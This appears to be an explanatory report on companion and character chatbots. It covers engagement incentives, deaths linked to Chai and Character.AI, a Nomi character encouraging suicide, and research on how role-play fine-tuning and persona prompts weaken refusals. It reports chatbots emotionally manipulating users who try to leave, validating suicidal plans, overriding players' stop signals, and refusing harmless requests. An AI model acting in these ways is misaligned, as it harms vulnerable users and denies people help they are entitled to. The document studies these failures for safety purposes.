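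Beauchamp settled on companion bots by trial and error. The first bots on Chai offered news and recipes, and hardly anyone used them. Then Beauchamp's sister, who was learning to program, submitted a therapist bot. The next day the app had 20 active users, who spent an average of 20 minutes each talking to it. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted to talk without being judged and to get a reply even at three in the morning. Later Chai let users write the prompt, choose a picture and name the character, and they created characters Beauchamp would never have guessed, such as playground bullies to argue with.

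Cost matters more for companion apps than for most chatbots because people talk to them for so long. Beauchamp described a typical Chai session as 90 minutes and about 150 messages. In its early days, Chai spent roughly a dollar per user per year on running its model, while Character.AI could afford perhaps a hundred times as much, and Chai's users complained that its characters were less intelligent. Character.AI, however, wasn't earning enough to cover the cost of training its own models, and open models saved it that expense.

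Cost does not explain why a developer would avoid post-training. A post-trained open model costs about as much to run as the base version of the same size, and its maker has already paid for the extra training. Cost can lead a developer to choose a small or open model, but a developer who tunes that model for character, or starts from the base version, must have another reason, such as voice or engagement.

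These models appeal to developers partly because they offer control. A developer with access to the weights can retrain the model on its own users' conversations as often as it likes. Character.AI's investors saw this as a major asset. Futurism quotes Sarah Wang, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, describing a "magical data feedback loop" in which use of the product improves the model. Chai's constant testing depends on the same freedom. OpenCharacter gave users some of this control by letting them choose a model that would not refuse them.

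Luong told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the incentive was to "just maximise engagement". The average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the site, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Campo had written a system that emailed users after several days of silence, with lines such as "I miss you" and a reference to their last conversation. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School professor interviewed for the same investigation, analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. In 37.4% of cases the character responded with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. A follow-up study found that such tactics could increase engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. These figures describe whole apps, so they do not show how much of the behaviour comes from the model.

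Colley was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI, a stricter platform. Luong gained the first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented the mother of a boy who died after using Character.AI, calls this competition "a race to the bottom". Fancsiki partly agreed, saying that a developer who only wanted money would drop all guardrails, but thought that stronger age checks would drive users elsewhere. If that is right, restrictions at one large company can push some of its most vulnerable users to sites with weaker models and no safety staff. The developers' accounts make this plausible, but nobody in the investigation measured how many people moved or what happened to them.

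Beauchamp maintains that Chai does people good, and told Latent Space that users with eating disorders and depression had said it helped them. People who felt worse are less likely to write and thank the company, but there is no reason to think these users were mistaken about their own experience. Brigham and colleagues review studies with mixed results. In one study of posts on a forum for people with AI partners, 25.4% reported a net benefit and 3.0% described harm, while other studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence.

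### A death linked to Chai

Reported deaths are the most serious evidence against these apps and also the hardest to interpret. The reports come from families, journalists and lawyers, and the people who died may have been in distress before they started using the app. Families have also sued over ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on fully post-trained models, so a death after heavy use of a companion app does not by itself show that lighter post-training was to blame.

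The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the first widely known case in 2023. A man in his thirties with two young children died by suicide after talking for six weeks with Eliza, a character on the Chai app. According to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), the man had become very anxious about climate change and had withdrawn from family and friends before turning to the app. His widow gave *La Libre* the chat logs, which show that Eliza told him his wife and children were dead, acted jealous of his wife, and wrote, "We will live together, as one person, in paradise." His widow said he had asked Eliza whether the chatbot would save the planet if he killed himself.

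"If it wasn't for Eliza, he would still be here," the widow said, as translated in Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* (2023). The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they cannot establish what her husband would have done without it. Vice reported no lawsuit or official finding on the cause. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called the case a serious precedent.

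The model in this case is unusually well documented. It was EleutherAI's GPT-J with additional training by Chai. Irvine and colleagues described Chai's engagement scorer at about the time the story broke, but there is no record of whether it was active in this man's conversations. Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. The company also said it had used reinforcement learning from human feedback.

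This case best fits the worry about lightly tuned models, but GPT-J was small even by the standards of 2023. Some of what Eliza wrote, such as the claim that the man's family was dead, may have been confusion that a larger model would have avoided even without safety training. The persona prompt is also uncertain, because Eliza was the name of Chai's default character and of several others that users had created with different personalities.

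The message about paradise also shows the weakness of Chai's safety measure, because it contains no word that would obviously appear on a list of unsafe terms. After the death, Chai began showing supportive text beneath messages on dangerous subjects. Vice tested the app with this feature and still got harmful answers about suicide when it asked for them.

### The deaths of Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer

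*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Juliana, who lived in Thornton, Colorado, died in November 2023. Her family sued Character.AI in September 2025, alleging that she had told one of its characters about her suicidal thoughts and that it had not directed her to help.

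Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to Character.AI's chatbots. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had negligently released a product that emotionally and sexually abused her son. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026), the suit alleges that the chatbots drew him into an exploitative relationship, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

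Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred it. The judge let the case continue. At that stage a court decides only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so the ruling was not a judgment against the company, though it is sometimes taken as one. The case never reached trial. KOA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) describes a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the suit over the 14-year-old has been settled. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by families in several states, including Florida and Colorado. No court has decided whether the chatbots caused either death.

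Both teenagers died before Character.AI announced in August 2024 that it would rely more on outside models, so the chatbots they used almost certainly ran on models the company had trained itself. These cases therefore involve a company that controlled every stage of training and chose to train for characters, rather than an app developer that lightly tuned someone else's open model. If the allegations are accurate, they are evidence that post-training protects people only when the developer makes protection one of its goals. Neither the model version used in each conversation nor the safety training it had received is public.

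The rest of the product may have mattered as much. After Garcia sued, Futurism's reporters searched the platform and found user-made characters, available to minors, that groomed users, encouraged eating disorders or romanticised suicide. Those were moderation failures. Anand has since argued that Character.AI is a role-play app, not a companion app. Brigham and colleagues found some support for such a distinction. Of the 30 apps they tried, 16, including Character.AI, let users create and share many characters, while 13, including Replika, centred on one companion or a few. But a lonely teenager can still return to the same character every night, whatever the platform's intended use, and Garcia's suit describes an intense relationship.

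Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) mentions the lawsuits over minors' deaths and the company's trouble earning money. A buyer could keep the characters and replace the model. It could also reverse the restrictions on minors, which Character.AI adopted voluntarily, and forty attorneys general have raised this possibility with the bankruptcy court.

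### The reports about Nomi

The best-known report about Nomi, a companion app made by Glimpse AI, appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2025. A man who enjoyed pushing chatbots to their limits, and who was not suicidal, was acting out a story with his Nomi companion when it encouraged him to kill himself and gave him explicit instructions. He told Glimpse AI, and a representative replied that the company took suicide seriously but did not want to censor its AI's "language and thoughts".

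The man had steered the conversation towards this subject, so the incident does not show how often Nomi behaves this way with people in danger. It does show that the app could produce such a reply and that nothing outside the model stopped it. Glimpse AI has not disclosed which model Nomi uses. The company might have started from a base model, weakened a post-trained one, or written a persona prompt strong enough to override a post-trained model's safety training. The conversation would look much the same to the user in each case.

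## What happens to refusals

Refusal is easier to measure than most safety behaviours, because a researcher can give a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it declines. The count usually drops when a developer tunes a post-trained model for character, and it is low on the character platforms researchers have tested. Fewer refusals mean less protection, but the count is weaker evidence than it seems of how an app treats a person in distress.

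### Base models recognise harm but refuse unreliably

Arditi and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal in post-trained models, then looked for it in the base versions of four models. Much as in the post-trained versions, the pattern was strong when the request was harmful and weak when it was harmless. Yet they wrote that base models do not refuse harmful requests. On this account, base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and safety training links that distinction to refusal.

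*Base LLMs refuse too*, a research post from September 2024, disputed the claim that base models do not refuse. The researchers gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their post-trained versions refused 90%. According to the post's summary, both kinds of model refused 3% of harmless requests.

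The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the prompts were different. Arditi and colleagues gave the base models a bare instruction, while the later researchers placed each request in a transcript where an assistant was about to reply. Assistants often refuse such requests in the text that models learn from, so a refusal is a likely continuation. A commenter on the post said a base model would probably predict a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous than an assistant. A companion app developer who presents the speaker as a gangster or a besotted lover removes much of the reason to expect a base model to refuse.

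Other readers questioned whether these were pure base models. Gemma's makers had filtered unsafe text out of the pretraining data, and the makers of Qwen 2, the successor to the Qwen model tested, had added instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. LLaMA 1 is better evidence because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT, and it refused about half of the requests. But many of its refusals were what the researchers call incompetent, meaning the model replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Pythia, an older base model trained on a public collection of text, refused only 13%. When the transcript opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every request, though many of these refusals were also incompetent.

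If a model fails to answer harmful prompts only because it lacks the skill, that protection disappears once the model improves. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) gives an extreme case. Before any tuning for the project, the model under test wrote Hausa, a West African language, too badly to give dangerous answers. It "refused" all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, but an automated judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

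More recent work suggests that base models do refuse unsafe requests, but that small changes to the start of a reply can stop them from refusing. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that use similar language. They supplied the first few characters of each reply and let the model write the rest. The model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of the unsafe requests with one opening and 42.4% with another that differed only in punctuation and spacing. They also compared the model's internal activity with its training documents, but both openings moved it towards the same kind of document, so the comparison does not explain the gap. Post-training makes the safer continuations much more likely, whereas a developer using a raw base model has to hope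 the conversation leads to them.

Developers can also make a model more cautious during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut the success rate of attacks on the resulting base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in another version. A base model released in 2026 may therefore refuse more often than one released in 2021, depending on its pretraining text.

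### Ninety-five characters

Role-play fine-tuning usually starts from a model that refuses nearly every harmful request. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that refusal remains after fine-tuning. In the paper's opening example, a model tuned to speak as Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, complies with a harmful request in his playful voice.

The researchers started with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model that Meta released in April 2024. They trained 95 copies, each on a different character from RoleBench, a public collection of characters' answers to general instructions and questions about their own lives. They then gave every copy harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of 520, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was a refusal.

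The original model refused 98.46% of the requests, and the 95 character models refused 74.78% on average. Across the full set, the number of requests a model did not refuse rose from about 8 to an average of about 131. The role-playing score, which measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer, rose from 19.6 to 27.3.

Refusal rates varied widely around the average, depending on the character. The model tuned to speak as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one tuned to speak as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9% and the Queen Catherine model 94.0%. This fits the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that training on a reply makes a model more like the sort of character who would give it, since a film murderer has no reason to refuse a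 request because it might hurt someone.

This result is partly reassuring for companion apps, since most AI partners are more like Queen Catherine than Freddy Krueger. But character platforms offer many villains, and even a model that refuses 94% of harmful requests complies with about four times as many as the original model did.

### Repairing the loss

Zhao and colleagues' repair has two steps. The first finds training examples that are likely to weaken safety for a particular character. For a prompt x and a training reply y, the researchers compute two scores:

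s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model writes the reply. π_role is the same probability when a prompt tells the model to play the character, and π_unsafe is the probability when the prompt also tells it to behave unsafely. An example counts as risky if s_unsafe is greater than s_role. Because both scores have the same denominator, this means the unsafe version of the character is more likely to have written the reply than the ordinary version is.

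The rule picked out 41% of the training examples for Gaston and 40% for Freddy Krueger, but only 20% for Stephen Hawking. The researchers read Gaston's examples and found that the risky ones were more abrasive and exaggerated than the rest.

The second step trains the model on all the examples while limiting how far it can drift on the risky ones. Training minimises

L = L_CE + λL_KL

L_CE is the usual loss, which falls as the model gets better at reproducing the character's replies. L_KL measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the original's on the risky examples, and is zero if they have not moved. λ sets how heavily L_KL is weighted. The model can still learn Gaston's boasting from the rest of the data, where this penalty does not apply, but the penalty discourages it from learning from the lines that an unsafe Gaston would be more likely to say.

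The researchers tested the repair with ten of the characters, three sets of harmful requests and two further models from 2024. The table shows the average percentage of requests each model refused.

| Model | Original | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 95.06 | 72.97 | 87.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.31 | 81.31 | 91.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.10 | 91.44 | 95.15 |

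The repair recovered about 64% of the lost refusals for Llama, 82% for Qwen and 56% for Gemma, with almost no change in the role-playing scores. The repaired Llama model still failed to refuse about 13% of the requests, compared with 5% for the original.

When the researchers applied the same penalty to a random selection of examples of equal size, the Llama model's refusal rate was 82.86%. So about ten of the fourteen points that the repair regained would have come from penalising drift on any part of the data, and four from finding the risky part. Small developers could therefore get much of the protection without the scoring step.

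Another method, ROSE, adjusts the model's word choices as it writes, without changing the tuned weights. It restored the refusal rate to 94.48%, almost the original level, but lost more than half of the role-playing gain. That loss makes it a poor choice for a developer who cares mainly about voice.

Results were less consistent for jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into answering. The Llama model's refusal rate on these fell from 78.8% to 46.1% after ordinary tuning, and the repair raised it only to 62.5%. The tuned Qwen and Gemma models, however, resisted jailbreaks slightly better than the originals, possibly because they had become less capable. Zhao and colleagues think role-play tuning made the models worse at reading coded messages, which some of the attacks use.

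### Harmless training data can have the same effect

The three models that Zhao and colleagues tuned are now old, and none has more than nine billion weights. The best later evidence is in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 tuned versions of eight post-trained models, including models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The largest had 32 billion weights. The training data consisted of general instructions, coding tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and none of it was about characters or harm. Most runs used only 1,600 examples.

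In 84 of the 138 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 of the lightly tuned versions in the main experiment, while training on mathematics problems did so in only one of the models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before tuning and with 34 to 59% after light tuning on general instructions or code. The rate rose less for Qwen3 32B, a larger and newer model, from 2.1% to between 13 and 22%.

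Some of the average drop in refusals in the experiment with 95 characters probably had nothing to do with role-play, because tuning on ordinary conversational answers can produce a drop as large. The gap between the Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine models is harder to explain this way, since both went through the same procedure. Almost any conversational tuning seems to put refusals at risk, and the choice of character then makes the loss larger or smaller.

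To investigate what had changed inside the models, Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity. They then applied the probe, unchanged, to the tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it separated the two kinds of request about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the reply begins, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, but had kept 87% of its size in the others.

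A tuned model is thus somewhat like the base models that Arditi and colleagues examined. It contains the information that a request is harmful, but that information leads to a refusal less often. The researchers caution that the model may not use all the information a probe can read. Still, the result suggests that an app developer can restore refusals without teaching the model to recognize harm.

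Companion developers are more likely to train on affectionate conversation than on coding tasks. Cheung and Yang (2026) tested this kind of training more directly in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*. They tuned four models on 1,431 examples from EmpatheticDialogues, a widely used collection of empathetic conversations, and then gave them 300 harmful instructions. The share of instructions followed rose from 40 to 75% for a Qwen model, from 60 to 88% for a Mistral model and from 37 to 59% for the small model SmolLM3. It fell from 94 to 90% for a Llama model.

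Empathy does not always have this effect. Training on a different collection, made up of emotional-support conversations, raised the rate in two of the models and lowered it in the other two. Cheung and Yang suspected that the cause was training data in which pleasant users always get pleasant answers, so that a model learns warmth and compliance together. To test a remedy, they rewrote ShareGPT, a separate collection of general chatbot conversations, so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the replies were warm and calming. Models tuned on this version gave fewer harmful answers than the untuned originals on both of the study's tests. When they repeated the experiment with mental-health conversations, data rewritten this way again gave better results than data rewritten only for warmth, in all four models.

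One of the two tests counts any reply without signs of refusal as harmful, which exaggerates the danger. The scores may also overstate how firmly the model refuses. In Cheung and Yang's example of a success, the model responds to a request about torture by warmly saying it isn't sure what the user means and offering to help if the user explains. The reply contains no harmful information, but it doesn't decline the request.

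### A persona prompt can push either way

A model's refusals can change even if its weights do not. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on language models. In one about favouritism between groups, models refused far less often when given either of two personas than when given none. It is unclear whether the personality mattered or whether any assigned role would have had the same effect.

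A persona can also make a model stricter. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a prompt that told a model to act as a safety monitor raised its refusals on one set of attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%. An app's use of a persona prompt therefore does not by itself show that its refusals are weaker. The effect depends on the persona, and few people want a companion that acts as a safety monitor.

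### Sixteen character platforms

Researchers ran all these experiments in laboratories, on models they had prepared themselves. Wei, Zhang and Tyson instead tested working products in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented at a security conference in February 2026. They chose 16 popular platforms, including Character.AI, JanitorAI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and excluded apps such as Replika that centre on one companion.

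On each platform, the researchers selected the 100 most popular characters they could identify and 100 others at random. They divided 5,000 questions among the popular characters, 50 to each, and did the same for the random ones. This produced 160,000 answers from 3,200 characters across all the platforms. The questions came from SALAD-Bench, which covers 16 kinds of harm, from fraud and illegal activity to false beliefs. The researchers started a new chat for each question and asked it twice, because some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user writes. An automated judge then rated the two answers together.

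The judge rated 65.1% of the 16 platforms' answers as unsafe, compared with 17.7% for ten general models given the same questions. The platforms' rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape to 80% for Joyland, and Character.AI had the third-lowest. Every general model stayed below 25%.

The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where their median was around 80%. But their gap with the general models was in some ways most striking for unfair portrayals of groups and for false beliefs, where the general models scored close to zero and the platforms' median was about 60%. A dark character may have dramatic reasons to threaten someone, but fewer to repeat a false claim about the real world as fact.

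Wei and colleagues also measured how often safe answers were refusals. Phi-4, a general model from Microsoft, had the highest rate, at about 40%. Most platforms had much lower rates, though JanitorAI's was 28%. Two general models, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, also had rates below 10%, yet gave unsafe answers less than a quarter of the time. They must have handled most of the remaining questions safely in some other way, perhaps by giving a harmless answer or correcting the premise.

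The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". This method works better for assistants than for characters, who may refuse in other words. For example, a model playing a pirate captain might roar that there will be no such talk aboard, and the search would miss it. Some of the difference in refusal rates may therefore come from how the models phrase refusals. The difference in unsafe answers doesn't depend on these phrases.

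Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those. The largest difference was about ten percentage points. Wei and colleagues suggest that platforms have less reason to tighten safety if doing so would make popular characters less appealing. The figures are consistent with this but do not establish it, because popular characters may belong more often to genres such as romance or crime.

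The type of character affected safety much as it had in the laboratory. Villains gave unsafe answers over 15 percentage points more often than the average for their platform, and cruel characters about 13 points more often. Humble or optimistic characters gave them about 10 points less often. Characters cast as friends were safer than average and those cast as lovers were less safe, though these differences were smaller, at 4 to 7 points. The result for lovers is relevant to companion apps because lover is one of the most common roles there.

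Wei and colleagues used the benchmark's "attack-enhanced" questions, which are harder to handle safely than plain ones and which few users ask a character out of nowhere. The 65% figure therefore doesn't mean that 65% of ordinary chats go wrong. They also asked only single questions, so the study could not show whether a character becomes more manipulative over weeks, or whether it would have answered more carefully once it had learned more about the user.

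Errors by the automated judge are a smaller problem. The judge agreed with the researchers on 85% of the 500 answers they rated themselves. It wrongly marked answers as safe almost as often as it wrongly marked them as unsafe, so it marked only about 4% more answers as unsafe than the researchers did. Errors of that size could not produce a gap of 47 percentage points unless the judge applied a much stricter standard to characters than to assistants.

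A more serious weakness is that the general models were not playing characters. The platforms differed from them in model, tuning, persona prompt and filters all at once. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet play the same characters. A persona prompt alone can reduce refusals, so some of the gap would probably have appeared even with a fully post-trained model.

### The case against counting refusals

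Wei and colleagues do not want platforms to eliminate every unsafe answer. They point out that fiction with only good and inoffensive characters would lack depth, and there is evidence that post-trained models struggle to play darker ones. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models act out scenes as 800 characters with explicit profiles, divided equally among moral heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model scored how faithful each performance was to the character, and the average was 3.21 for heroes and 2.62 for villains.

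The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who were not yet malicious. Models were especially bad at playing deceitful or manipulative characters and often turned a subtle schemer into someone who was merely angry. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. That is plausible, but they compared characters, not training methods, and a good villain may be harder for anyone to write. If they are right, a developer of interactive fiction has a legitimate reason to prefer a model that refuses less.

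Playing a character well includes judging when to stop the fiction. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a menacing game character, staying in character while respecting a player's signals that the scene had gone too far. Another model simulated the players. The two open models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, tended to override the player's signals, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to break character. Both behaviours violated the instructions, but overriding the signals is worse because it may really upset the player, while breaking character only makes the game less enjoyable.

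A villain can threaten, lie and gloat without giving accurate instructions for a real crime. Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish between the toxicity users may expect from a criminal character and usable criminal advice. Tests such as AdvBench mostly count the second kind of failure, so a developer could improve the score without making the villain less hostile.

Refusing too much is also a problem. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of someone who asks where to "shoot a good photo". *Beyond Safe Data* describes stranger cases, in which a safety-trained model refused to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style on the grounds that the style was inappropriate, and refused to design an advertisement for nappies on the grounds that it would not help with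 children's products.

In a companion app, refusing a safe request by mistake could do more than annoy the user. People talk to companions about violence they have suffered, frightening thoughts and sex, using words that a crude safety rule would catch. Someone who finally describes an assault and gets a stock refusal may conclude that the subject is shameful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, which is why XSTest also includes safe ones.

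Developers may be able to reduce false refusals without losing the justified ones. Kim and Kim argue that stock refusal sentences in training data encourage a model to react to surface features of a request. When they trained models only on the reasons for declining, false refusals fell and safety stayed comparable. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a model to take on a safe role with its own values and manner, using only a few refusal examples. Both methods suit companion apps better than the usual approach, because a character can give a reason or act on a value in its own voice. Neither was developed for companions, and it is unclear whether the benefits would remain after later tuning for warmth.

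### What a low refusal rate means for someone in distress

The most direct danger of a low refusal rate is that the model is more likely to comply when a distressed user asks for something that could hurt them.

But most conversations about distress contain nothing to refuse. The invented user who writes late at night says that nobody would notice if they were gone, but does not ask for anything. A model that refuses every request in AdvBench might still reply to this person coldly, and the Freddy Krueger model's score does not show how it would reply. Recognising that someone may be suicidal is part of crisis handling, which needs its own tests. A model that refuses often could even do harm here if it treated the whole subject as forbidden and ended the conversation.

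Counting single replies also misses harm that builds up slowly, which can happen without any one message that a model should have refused. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its safety measure judges one message at a time and cannot detect how a character persuades someone, or makes something harmful seem normal, over a long conversation.

The risk also depends on who is using the app. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a companion platform on GPT-4.1, a fully post-trained model, with persona prompts based on popular Character.AI characters. For a week, 102 adults talked to characters of their choice. The researchers found that when risky content appeared and how long it lasted varied more among people who began the study with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety. The study excluded anyone with a current serious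 mental-health condition, so it probably understates the differences among real users. Because all the participants used the same model, a single refusal rate for that model would not show these differences.

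## What happens to crisis handling

In published tests, companion apps respond to suicidal users much worse than most general assistants do. They seldom mention a helpline, and they often go along with a suicide plan or agree with the user's reasons for wanting to die, usually in a friendly tone.

### What a sound response contains

Researchers can't randomly assign people to different ways of helping a suicidal friend, so advice for the public rests mainly on agreement among experts. For *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) asked 41 suicide-prevention professionals and 35 people who had been suicidal to rate 436 pieces of advice for friends and relatives. They kept the 164 that at least 80% of each group endorsed. For *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions*, Jorm, Ross and Colucci (2018)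 compared eight such panels, including ones from Japan, India, Sri Lanka and the Philippines, and found 18 actions that all eight endorsed.

The 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline's *BeThe1To Help* campaign, run by the US crisis line, teaches a shorter version in five steps. An archived helpline page, *help someone else*, lists them as ask, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect, and follow up. For a chatbot, the advice amounts to five elements of crisis handling:

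- recognising danger, and taking every mention of suicide seriously even if the person has no plan;
- asking directly whether the person is thinking about suicide, whether they have a plan, and when they mean to act on it;
- listening with empathy while the person talks about their feelings and their reasons for wanting to die;
- giving no instructions, encouragement or help with preparations, even inside a story;
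- connecting the person to people who have supported them before and to a service that answers at any hour.

Crisis guidelines for chatbots need to warn against helping with a suicide plan, because a chatbot may do this while role-playing a character. Guidelines for friends and relatives hardly need that warning.

The agreed list does not include telling a suicidal person that they are loved and would be missed, which professionals from English-speaking countries were less likely to endorse than several other panels. The devoted companion in the invented example says much the same thing when it tells the user it would be lost without them. The archived helpline page also warns against glib reassurance and promising to keep the conversation secret. A character cast as a confidant might readily make that promise.

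Giving a user in crisis a phone number is only the minimum a chatbot should do. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the helpline Crisis Text Line, describes interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line that a chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Tests that count referrals therefore can't show whether anyone got help.

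### Why it takes training

Most people do not respond this way without being taught. Ross and colleagues note that members of the public are often unsure what the warning signs of suicide are or what to do about them. Even health professionals can be reluctant to ask about suicide. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. But in *Practitioners’ perspective*, a study of staff who treat cancer patients, several said they feared that asking might give a patient the idea.

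Teaching people to ask about suicide is possible but slow. *Effects of gatekeeper trainings from the Austrian national suicide prevention program* reports that participants who saw warning signs asked about suicide slightly more often after the course than before it (effect size 0.16). How they ask also matters. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that doctors' phrasing biases the answers. For example, a casual "you're not thinking of anything silly, are you?" makes it easy to say no.

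A base model learns from people who behave like this. In the invented example, sixty of every hundred people comforted the user. If one in ten of those people also asked about suicide, a model that imitated people perfectly would ask six times in a hundred. Friends often commiserate and agree with each other's complaints about work or family, usually without harm. But when someone says that everyone would be better off without them, agreeing confirms the belief.

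Developers can't safely let another model sort good replies from bad ones without checking its judgment. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which chatbots rated possible responses to suicidal patients. The chatbots rated warm or validating responses higher than suicide experts did, even when the experts considered the responses inappropriate. A companion developer who used such a model to score training examples could end up rewarding a kind tone and neglecting whether the reply is appropriate.

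### How errors accumulate

Companion conversations are long, so a modest rate of bad replies can affect most of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one reply in ten is harmful and that replies are independent of each other. The chance that a 20-reply conversation contains at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

or about 88%. Only about 4% of conversations would contain five or more.

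Real replies are not independent, because a model writes each one from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once a character has agreed that the user is a burden, the model is most likely to keep agreeing. The user may also say more about a plan to a companion that seems to approve of it. A model that has already asked about suicide and suggested a helpline is more likely to stay careful.

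Harmful replies therefore tend to cluster. If they all occurred in one conversation out of five and made up half of the replies there, one reply in ten would still be harmful overall, but nearly all of the affected conversations would contain at least five harmful replies. Testers have to run whole conversations to find out whether an app's harmful replies are clustered or spread out.

### Eight chatbots and six simulated people

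The most detailed comparison of this kind is MIRROR-Eval, by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the public versions of six products: Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. They tested Character.AI with three personas (Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist), all on the platform's default model, PipSqueak 2.

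A language model, Gemma 3 27B, simulated six people: a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. Each had a detailed history based partly on Singaporean research into suicides. In half of the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no specific plan, and in the other half they were explicitly planning suicide. Each chatbot had ten conversations with each person at each of these two stages.

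Another model, GPT-5.4, then assessed the transcripts turn by turn for how much danger the user was in, whether the chatbot had recognised it, and which of nine harmful and seven protective behaviours each reply contained. The harmful behaviours include validating hopeless beliefs, portraying suicide as peaceful, discouraging professional help and presenting the chatbot as better than human company. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-5.4 counted five or more instances of harmful behaviour, several of which could come from one reply.

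| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

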